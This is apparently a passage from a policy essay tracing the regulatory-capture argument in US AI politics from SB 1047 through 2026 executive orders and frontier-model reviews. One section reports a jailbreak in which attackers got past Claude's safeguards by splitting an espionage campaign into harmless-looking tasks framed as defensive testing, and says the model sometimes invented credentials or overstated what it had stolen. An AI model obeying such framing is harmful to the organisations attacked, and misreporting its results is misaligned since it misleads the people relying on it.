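Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argued more carefully in Fortune (2024) that developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off, and that academic and public-sector research would suffer most. The bill's final text removed the worry about shutdowns for anyone who had downloaded the weights, but not for a laboratory that paid for access to a company's servers. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who supported the bill, reported in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with funding from a16z, and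 that neither her op-ed nor the members of Congress who cited it had mentioned this.

Andreessen's firm objected that the state could move the threshold until it covered start-ups, and that the bill favoured closed models over open ones. In its first objection, the firm overlooked the dollar amounts, which were fixed at least in the final version of the bill. The second objection is stronger, for the reasons already given about published weights. The Heritage Foundation's *California’s Gift to Big Tech* (2024) went further and said the bill would create "insurmountable barriers to entry". That was an exaggeration, because a new company could train a model for $90 million without meeting any of the developer's duties.

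Understanding AI gave a better version of this argument in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. If liability made Meta keep its next model private, start-ups that build on its free models would lose their cheapest supplier, even though the law did not apply to them. Mozilla raised a similar concern in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), that the bill would help consolidate AI in a few large companies. The likelihood of this depended on how often powerful models would fail their safety tests, which nobody knew in 2024.

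The trade associations made the same argument on behalf of smaller companies that competed with their largest members. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the bill would hurt start-ups that competed by using open models. NetChoice (2024), whose members include Google and Meta, also called the harms theoretical and pointed out that nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill applied to models more powerful than any then available.

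### The case for

The bill's best-known supporters were Bengio and Hinton, who signed a letter with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed that it had no licensing regime and that nobody needed the government's permission to train a model. This directly answered the 2023 complaint about licensing, though they could have said more about the ban on risky releases.

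Bengio (2024) wrote in an op-ed that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was good in every circumstance. He compared the bill to safety rules for cars, electrical appliances and buildings. The comparison is imperfect for open models because a developer can't recall published weights the way a car maker can recall a faulty car.

Supporters of the bill also had interests. Fortune (2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and that his centre received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to people worried about existential risk. Another letter, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, came from researchers who said they disagreed about the bill and its risks but still wanted Newsom to sign it.

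Critics associated with Y Combinator, the start-up incubator, claimed that the bill could send developers to prison for releasing a model that caused harm. Wiener called this "false and absurd". The earlier version of the bill made it a crime to lie to the state in a compliance certificate, so developers could have gone to prison for lying, but not for the harm itself.

### What the companies said

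The companies set out their positions between June and August. The full letters from OpenAI (2024) and Anthropic (2024) are public. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes at length from the letter by Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman. Politico's newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) summarises the letter from Google's policy head, Alice Friend. Musk gave his view in a post on X, which Wikipedia's article quotes.

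| Company | When and how | Position | Reasons or requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June, letter | Critical | The bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks |
| Meta | June, letter | Critical | It demanded standards that didn't exist and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" |
| Anthropic, before amendment | 23 July, letter | Would support it if amended | Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let companies write their own protocols; punish them mainly after a catastrophe |
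| OpenAI | 21 August, letter | Opposed | Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, not states |
| Anthropic, after amendment | 21 August, letter | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs, without certainty | Still worried about audits, injunctions and the 72-hour reporting rule |
| Elon Musk | August, post on X | California "should probably pass" it | He had favoured regulating AI for over 20 years |

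In 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture regulation by spreading fear. When SB 1047 was moving through California's legislature a year later, Altman's OpenAI opposed it, Google, the parent company of Hassabis's DeepMind, criticised it, and Amodei's Anthropic would not support it until Wiener had weakened it. None of the companies' known letters asked for licensing or a lower threshold. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to raise the compute threshold but not lower it. It also proposed setting the limit for fine-tuned models at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, which would have exempted more of its potential competitors.

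One of Anthropic's requests does fit the accusation. The July draft contained a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which might have kept small customers from getting worse terms than large ones. Anthropic asked Wiener to delete the section, arguing that it was irrelevant to catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the market. The final bill does not include it. Anthropic's reasons may have been sincere, but the request also suited its interests as a seller of AI models.

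Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, mocked opponents for calling it a Trojan horse for regulatory capture while OpenAI, Google and Meta fought it. The point is fair against Heritage, since most of Big Tech opposed the bill that supposedly favored it. Meta's opposition is less of a problem for the critics than the blog implied, because Meta published its models' weights and LeCun had never accused Meta of wanting the rules.

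A critic could reply that because the bill exempted newcomers, a company that wanted protection from them had no reason to support it. That reply is consistent with the claim about motive, but it contradicts the claim that the bill would have shut newcomers out.

### Whether the companies wanted rules they could shape

OpenAI's letter offers a stronger defence of the critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company supported the bill's aim of safe development but that frontier models needed federal rules, because weapons and competition with China were national matters. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision. Kwon objected to giving state officials responsibility for weapons risks, but he didn't name any duty that OpenAI would have found too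 burdensome.

Kwon cited three bills as examples of federal legislation "to regulate frontier AI models". One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which dealt with the American AI Safety Institute and which OpenAI had endorsed. The other two would have funded research resources and education. So OpenAI opposed a binding state law and offered as an alternative a federal institute that worked with the companies and could not compel them. Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could revoke licences, but Kwon's letter didn't mention one.

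Anthropic's requests can be read the same way. It wanted companies to decide what went into their protocols, and judges to consult those protocols after a disaster. Leading companies, Anthropic first, had already written voluntary policies of this kind. Under the final bill, a court would compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers. Critics could say that this made the leading laboratories' practices the legal standard for everyone who came after them. Anthropic's own explanation was that its policy had proved ambiguous the first time the company applied it to a product, and that a state agency would probably do worse. I find it hard to see how a critic who thought the bill too vague and its regulator too powerful could object to Anthropic asking for changes that addressed both complaints.

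This defence mostly describes Olney's nominal supervision or corrosive capture, rather than the burdensome rules that Ng and Andreessen had accused the companies of seeking. A company might want both at different times, with federal licensing as the long-term aim and no California law in the meantime. But a theory that counts both support for a rule and opposition to it as signs of capture needs further evidence. For OpenAI, that evidence would have been active support for a federal bill with binding duties on frontier developers, but OpenAI named no such bill in its letter.

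### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) explained his veto in a message to the state Senate on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, when smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He thought this would give the public false confidence. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

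Newsom's complaint about deployment resembles the electric-motor argument that Ng made to the US Senate in December 2023. Both apply poorly to biological weapons, and the bill was mainly about harms of that kind.

Ng and Newsom drew opposite conclusions from the danger of small models. Ng argued that rules about models were a mistake in general. Newsom said the bill might miss some dangerous models, which suggests a law that covers more developers, including ones with much less money than OpenAI. A critic worried about barriers to entry should have objected to such a law even more than to the bill. Newsom also rejected the risk claim, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

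Newsom's veto message does not mention regulatory capture. It also does not mention incumbents, start-ups, competition between companies or open source, which Ng, Mozilla and a16z had written about for months. Newsom began his case by saying that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he expressed concern about curtailing innovation. This interest in protecting the state's industry is closer to Macron's reasoning than to LeCun's.

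Newsom may still have heard the argument. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that eight members of Congress from California had asked him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi had cited Li when she opposed it. Lovely pointed out that on the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of AI advisers with Li's name first. Lovely regarded the outcome as a victory for Big Tech over democracy, which turns the capture accusation against the bill's opponents. The companies did lobby against the bill, but Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires showing that the lobbying influenced Newsom and that the veto was against the public interest. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the preceding month.

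Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on its report. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, though it still applied to large developers.

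## 2025: the argument in the White House

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, with Vance as vice president. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, known in the press as the "AI czar". Sacks also co-hosted the All-In podcast, and Gurley had given his talk at its 2023 summit. Until then, investors and researchers had mostly brought the capture argument to officials from outside government, but now some officials already believed it.

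### Vance in Paris

Vance gave his first major speech on AI as vice president on 11 February, at a summit in Paris that followed the one at Bletchley. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology, and that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an incumbent's advantage. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments ought to ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

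Vance's advice is good, and he put it as a question. But his claim about who was demanding regulation was out of date. It fitted Altman and Microsoft in 2023, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all resisted SB 1047, and the bill's best-known supporters were academics. Vance named no company, so his listeners couldn't tell which incumbents he meant.

For evidence of regulation's effects, he cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that he said left smaller firms with endless compliance costs and led some to block European users. The claim about effects requires this kind of evidence, but the comparison is loose because the privacy law applies to nearly every business that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas the frontier-model rules then under discussion would have applied to only a handful of developers.

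Vance promised that American laws would keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field. In the same speech he warned foreign governments against putting more pressure on American technology companies, and criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. The act's strictest duties fall on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, most of them owned by the largest companies in the world. Vance objected to censorship, so he wasn't contradicting himself, but his criticism of foreign regulation still defended the incumbents he warned against in the US.

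He also said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", but added at the end that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window", and that it was a matter of focus. He never argued that the catastrophic dangers were imaginary. His version of the argument combined the effect claim with a hint of the motive claim, as it had in the Senate the year before, but he was now stating government policy.

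### Altman drops licensing

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again, before the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe and make companies get approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked for an agency that could license powerful models and revoke those licences. He now wanted a light federal framework, and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified beside him. Microsoft had proposed licences for models and data centres in 2023.

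This counts against the motive claim. If OpenAI wanted a licence as a barrier to entry, it gave up on the idea quickly, while it was still one of the market leaders. A defender of the claim can answer that the barrier had become less useful to OpenAI. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of a model that reasoned almost as well as OpenAI's best. An American licence wouldn't have bound DeepSeek, so it would have protected OpenAI from domestic rivals while slowing it down against a foreign one. The newsletter essay on licensing and moats had predicted this problem in 2023.

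The change is just as awkward for anyone who took Altman's 2023 testimony as sincere concern. He had said he wanted licences for later, more capable systems. By May 2025 the models were much more capable, so by his own reasoning the case for licences was stronger. He may have changed his mind about the risk or decided other measures would deal with it, but he didn't give the committee a detailed explanation.

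The simplest reading is that OpenAI asked each Congress for roughly what it was open to. Many senators in 2023 wanted an agency, and in 2025 the committee's chairman wanted deregulation. If so, both sets of testimony would be poor evidence of what the company believes, and the motive claim would describe, at most, a strategy that OpenAI tried for a while. Critics who still accused AI companies of seeking protective rules needed a different example, and by the autumn the White House had found one in Anthropic.

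### The moratorium on state laws

Congress had passed no general AI law, but states were passing many laws on AI. Cruz floated a pause on state AI laws at a hearing in May, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, and House Republicans put one into the budget package that Trump called the "big, beautiful bill". It would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress would have preempted these state laws without setting any rules of its own.

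Senate rules limit budget bills to spending and revenue, so Cruz tied the pause to money for rural broadband. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes an early version that applied to $500 million in new funding. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said a later draft held the whole $42 billion programme hostage. She said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that states would have had to choose between broadband money and enforcing their own consumer protections.

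Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines. Cantwell counted among the opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups from the Center for American Progress on the left to the Heritage Foundation on the right. A year earlier, Heritage had attacked SB 1047 as a gift to Big Tech. Its two positions are compatible, because one can oppose a particular state's AI law and still think states should be free to pass such laws.

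Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the key opponent. She first agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, but she then withdrew. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* quotes her saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Other Republican dissenters objected that the moratorium would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

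Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Cruz voted with the majority once the compromise had collapsed, so the vote overstates how many senators opposed the idea. He blamed the defeat on opponents including China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that wanted to use state rules to "mandate woke AI", but did not mention the Republican governors who had also opposed the moratorium.

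In this debate, the moratorium's opponents made the capture argument. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes Megan Garcia, one of a group of parents whose children had died after online harms, who said the moratorium gave AI companies "exactly what they want", a chance to sell dangerous products with no rules and no accountability. That is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and they had named preemption as one of its tools. Garcia's remark isn't evidence that the companies had got the provision written, which would be needed to show capture.

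### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July the administration published its AI Action Plan (policy sections reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), which was its fullest statement on open-weight models. It argued that start-ups can use such models without depending on a closed developer, and that researchers need access to weights for rigorous experiments. The administration left the decision to publish with the developer and promised only a "supportive environment". Most of the measures under that heading were about access to computing power. The administration wanted a market in which start-ups and academics could buy computing as traders buy commodities, without signing long contracts with the big cloud companies.

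The plan adopted part of the diagnosis Khan had made in 2024, when she blamed entrenchment on dependence on cloud companies and closed models. But it also ordered a review of the FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to make sure that none advanced legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Khan's inquiry into the cloud companies' investments in AI developers had been one of the agency's main pieces of work on AI competition.

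The plan was milder on state laws than the moratorium. Federal agencies that funded AI projects were to consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding if the state's rules might hinder the project. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its own authority. The plan also recognized states' right to pass "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive, a concession three weeks after the 99 to 1 vote, but agencies would decide which laws were prudent.

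The capture argument is missing from those policy sections, which contain no accusation that an American company exaggerated danger or wanted protective rules. The closest thing to it is the administration's complaint that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The administration based its case against regulation on red tape and competition with China.

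The plan also doesn't support the risk claim. The administration wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national-security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to test frontier models for those risks. It also said that engineers often can't explain why a model gives a particular output. Casado had wrongly told the Senate that this problem was solved. These passages are hard to reconcile with Cruz's remark in 2024 that the existential dangers were all theoretical, although a risk to national security is not necessarily a risk to human survival.

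In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed much of the White House plan, including its emphasis on infrastructure and safety testing, and also asked for strict export controls on chips and a transparency standard for developers. The plan itself had called for stronger enforcement of the chip controls, although a critic could call them protective because they weaken Chinese rivals that publish open-weight models.

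### What California and New York enacted

Two states passed safety laws for frontier models in 2025, neither of which requires a licence. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on 29 September. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to amend it.

SB 53 has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new frontier model at release, tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer. It must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic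 risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

Wiener had dropped most of the provisions that open-source developers feared. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audit, and it does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Large developers must describe how they protect their weights from theft, but this applies only to unreleased weights, so they remain free to publish them.

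| Law | Who has the main duties | Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Anyone training above 10^26 operations at a cost over $100 million | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million; lighter duties for smaller ones | No |
| RAISE Act as passed in June | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Yes |
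| RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | No |

The amended New York law largely copies California's, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates a new office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A super PAC funded by AI investors later targeted Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the law.

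A revenue threshold meets the main objection to compute thresholds better than SB 1047's dollar figure did, because better chips don't give a start-up $500 million in revenue. Ng had made a similar proposal to the Senate, asking for stricter rules on companies with more users. The weakness of a revenue threshold is that a well-funded newcomer could train a very large model while earning little revenue. In California, such a company would be exempt from the framework requirement but would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

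### Sacks against Anthropic

The dispute that brought the motive claim into the White House began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures, and some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade others that the creatures aren't real. He said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes seemed to act as though it was aware of being a tool, and that AI was beginning to help build its successors.

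Clark called himself an optimist about the technology but also "deeply afraid". He proposed that people worried about jobs, children's mental health or misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) should force companies like his to publish what they know. He didn't mention licences, open-weight models or any state bill.

The next day Sacks, the president's chief adviser on AI, answered on X with the same argument Ng and Andreessen had made. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" damaging start-ups.

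Some of Clark's speech supports the charge of fear-mongering, but none of it shows that Anthropic wanted rules that hurt newcomers, which Sacks needed to show. Clark wanted to tell far more people what AI companies were worried about, and he said a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". A reader who already suspected Anthropic could take that as a plan to frighten the public and then get laws passed. But Clark concluded that companies should listen to the public first, and the rule he asked for was aimed at "us".

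Clark and Sacks both replied over the following week. Clark said he found the attack perplexing because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues. He wrote on X that working with start-ups had led the company to change its views on regulation and see the importance of a federal standard. Sacks said he was stating a policy disagreement, not singling Anthropic out, and noted that the government had recently approved its models for federal use. He also gave further grounds for the charge, saying that Anthropic had opposed the moratorium, backed SB 53 and hired officials from the Biden administration. He accused the company of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* points out that this accusation is the background to much of what Amodei wrote next.

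On 20 October Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said some other laboratories clearly disregarded safety. Hoffman sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, and had been an early backer of OpenAI, so he was praising a competitor. Sacks replied by attacking him for his large donations to Democrats. Hoffman had vouched for Anthropic's character, as Blumenthal and Marcus had for Altman's in 2023, but did not address how the rules it preferred would affect start-ups.

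Amodei (2025) gave the most detailed reply on 21 October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He began by agreeing with Vance that people should get the most out of AI's benefits while limiting its harms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reports that he called some accounts of the company's positions "inaccurate claims", noted that Anthropic had praised Trump's executive orders on AI, and mentioned meeting the president at an energy summit in July. Amodei said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. He also said that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, and that the Senate had rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

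Amodei's point about SB 53 is mostly right but slightly overstated, because a small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has the lighter duties. But very few companies below the revenue threshold would train a model that large, and a start-up that builds on someone else's model has no duties under the law. The law's heaviest costs fall on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so Anthropic's support for it does not fit well with the claim that the company wanted a barrier to entry.

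Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation is weaker still. In July, Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals. Anthropic didn't write most of them, and many concern deepfakes, hiring or other matters outside frontier safety. Anthropic had also withheld its support from SB 1047 until Wiener weakened it. The charge is partly accurate because the company had argued against the moratorium and endorsed SB 53, which made it the most prominent AI developer in favour of letting states act.

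A better argument against Anthropic would be that SB 53 changed little for the company while satisfying some of the public demand for supervision. The law made published safety policies compulsory, but Anthropic and its main rivals already published them voluntarily. That is closer to what Olney told the railroad president than to what Andreessen called a cartel. Anthropic could fairly reply that companies can't quietly abandon a legal duty as they can a voluntary policy.

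Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, invests in start-ups, and he served in the White House under ethics waivers. The New York Times reported in November that he still held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied that he was profiting from his position. Like Andreessen and Gurley, he had an investor's reason to dislike regulation when he made the accusation of self-interest. His holdings do not refute his argument, just as Clark's stake in Anthropic does not refute Clark's fears. Sacks repeated the accusation in 2026.

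### LeCun and the espionage report

Anthropic gave its critics another occasion to criticise it on 13 November, when it published a report on a spying campaign. The company said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, its AI model, to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers broke the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

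Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, responded that AI would destroy people sooner than they thought unless regulation became a national priority. LeCun told him on X that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". He wrote that these people were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun was about to leave Meta to found his own company.

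There were fair reasons to doubt the report. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces others would need to confirm the attack, and the 80 to 90 percent figure was the company's own. Anthropic also argued that Claude was valuable for defence, a claim that could help it sell the model. But it also reported details that made Claude look less capable, including that it had sometimes invented login credentials or claimed to have stolen secrets that were already public.

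LeCun's explanation of the motive fits the incident poorly, because the attackers used a closed model and Anthropic had to admit that spies had got past its safeguards, which was embarrassing for a company accused of promoting closed models. The incident could still serve as an argument against open models, whether or not Anthropic intended that, because Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts and the developer of an open model could not. LeCun was right that a frightened senator is more likely to support a broad rule, but he didn't point to any passage in which Anthropic asked for limits on open models.

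### The December order

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with listed laws could lose some broadband money, which Cruz had also used as leverage. Sacks and the president's science adviser were to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws.

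In the order, Trump argued that American companies were in a race with adversaries and needed to be free to innovate, and that fifty different sets of rules made compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also said that some states were regulating beyond their own borders and that some were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. A draft that leaked in November had been closer to Sacks's language and reportedly blamed the state laws on a strategy of regulatory capture through fear. That claim was not in the signed order, in which Trump accused no company of exaggerating danger to win protective rules.

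| Statement | Accuses companies of wanting protective rules | Argues that rules hurt small firms | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance's Paris speech, February | Suggests it, without names | Yes | Jobs, free speech, growth |
| AI Action Plan, July | No | Only in praising open models | China, red tape, wasted federal money |
| Sacks's posts, October | Yes, Anthropic | Yes | "Woke AI" |
| Executive order, December | No | Yes, because of 50 sets of rules | Foreign rivals, ideological bias, reach across state borders |

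By the end of 2025, officials had made the motive claim in remarks and posts, but it was not in the plan or the order that directed agencies. There was a practical reason to leave it out of the order, since a court asked to strike down SB 53 would consider whether California had burdened interstate commerce or conflicted with federal law, and Anthropic's reasons for supporting the bill would hardly matter. The argument against having 50 sets of rules also doesn't depend on motives, and someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously can accept it. Amodei and Altman both said they wanted one federal standard.

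The patchwork argument is less persuasive for frontier safety than for AI rules in general. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants in 20 states may well face 20 different laws, but a frontier developer faced two, and New York had rewritten its law to match California's. Hochul signed New York's law about a week after Trump's order.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Trump told Sacks to exempt child-safety laws from the proposed preemption, a protection Blackburn had wanted when she broke with Cruz.

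## January to August 2026: new calls for testing and the defence of open models

Early in 2026 the Trump administration was still acting on the capture argument. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that would impose safety and transparency requirements on AI companies. In March, in the letter that opens The Batch's *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, Andrew Ng accused an "anti-AI coalition" of constantly looking for arguments to slow AI down. This differs somewhat from the charge he made in 2023, because a company that wants a barrier to entry wants to keep building while its rivals can't, and a general slowdown would hurt it as well.

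By May the administration was planning to examine the most powerful models before release. It changed its position because of a model from Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of fear-mongering seven months earlier.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the executive order

Anthropic had given about 50 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House considered the model a national-security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to search Microsoft's products for weaknesses. Meanwhile, government lawyers were in court defending a decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", made after the company refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models.

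Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, saw this as the return of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. By then, Sacks had stepped down as AI czar to join the president's council of science advisers.

None of this refuted Vance's warning in Paris about incumbents who ask for safety rules. But that warning matters most when the incumbent's word is the only evidence of danger, and the NSA had Mythos and could see for itself what the model did.

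On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, the order asks developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It states that nothing in the section containing this request authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump's order asks for access to the model itself, which Biden's order hadn't, but it doesn't compel developers to do anything. Biden's order had compelled them to report large training runs and share their test results.

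Critics doubted that the reviews were voluntary, since the government had already retaliated against Anthropic over the Pentagon contract. They also objected that the benchmarks were classified and that companies had no written standards to meet and no means of appeal. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework it developed for these reviews. That should trouble anyone who worries about capture, because outsiders can't check whether one company gets an easier review than another, and a newcomer can't find out what the government will expect of it. Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

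### Ng's "close call"

In a letter in The Batch that week, Ng called the order "a close call" but "a reasonable compromise" between encouraging AI and protecting security. He thanked Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, for helping to keep it reasonable. He had feared a much more burdensome order.

The letter matters because Ng accepted that the danger was real. In 2023 he had expected AI that finds software flaws to help defenders unless the attacker had much better tools. He now thought that Mythos had made that exception apply for a time. He expected defenders to win in the long run because they can patch the bugs the software finds, but until they did, well-funded attackers could exploit flaws that nobody yet had the resources to fix. He called this "a legitimate risk" and supported the order's defensive measures and its voluntary sharing of models.

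He did not withdraw the accusation of capture. He wrote that lobbyists had spent years using "science-fiction narratives" such as human extinction to win burdensome rules, and that defeating those rules had taken a lot of work. A real risk would give the same lobbyists a stronger argument. This position is coherent and separates the claim about risk from the claim about motive better than most critics had, because it allows that people with bad motives for wanting a rule may also be able to point to a good reason for it.

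Ng's example of overregulation was hair braiding. Many American states require hundreds of hours of training before anyone may braid hair for money, although the worst likely outcome is lice or an infection. He would rather have no rule at all. Stigler had used occupational licences in much the same way. But the braiding example depends on the risk being tiny, which Ng had just said was not true of Mythos, so it works better as a warning about how rules grow than as a guide to regulating Mythos. More broadly, he advised governments unsure of their judgement to wait, since in many cases "no regulation will be better than over-regulation".

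### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. The controls took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners approved by the government. It released the model publicly in July after testing and negotiations.

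In this case the administration did what its order had said it would not do, to the company it had accused of seeking regulation. If Anthropic had publicised the dangers of Mythos to win protection from competitors, the first results were a cap on its customers and more than two weeks without its best products. This doesn't rule out that motive, since a strategy can backfire, but it does suggest that frightening officials is a risky way to gain such protection. In a later letter, Ng complained that the government and Anthropic had each shown their power to control AI by restricting what others could do with frontier models.

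### Three proposals for testing

Within about five weeks in June and July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three executives LeCun had accused in 2023, each published a plan for overseeing frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that critics feared capture, and that the people lobbying hardest for regulation had the most money and computing power. Each plan is modelled on an existing regulator, but the plans differ in who pays, who is exempt and who writes the tests.

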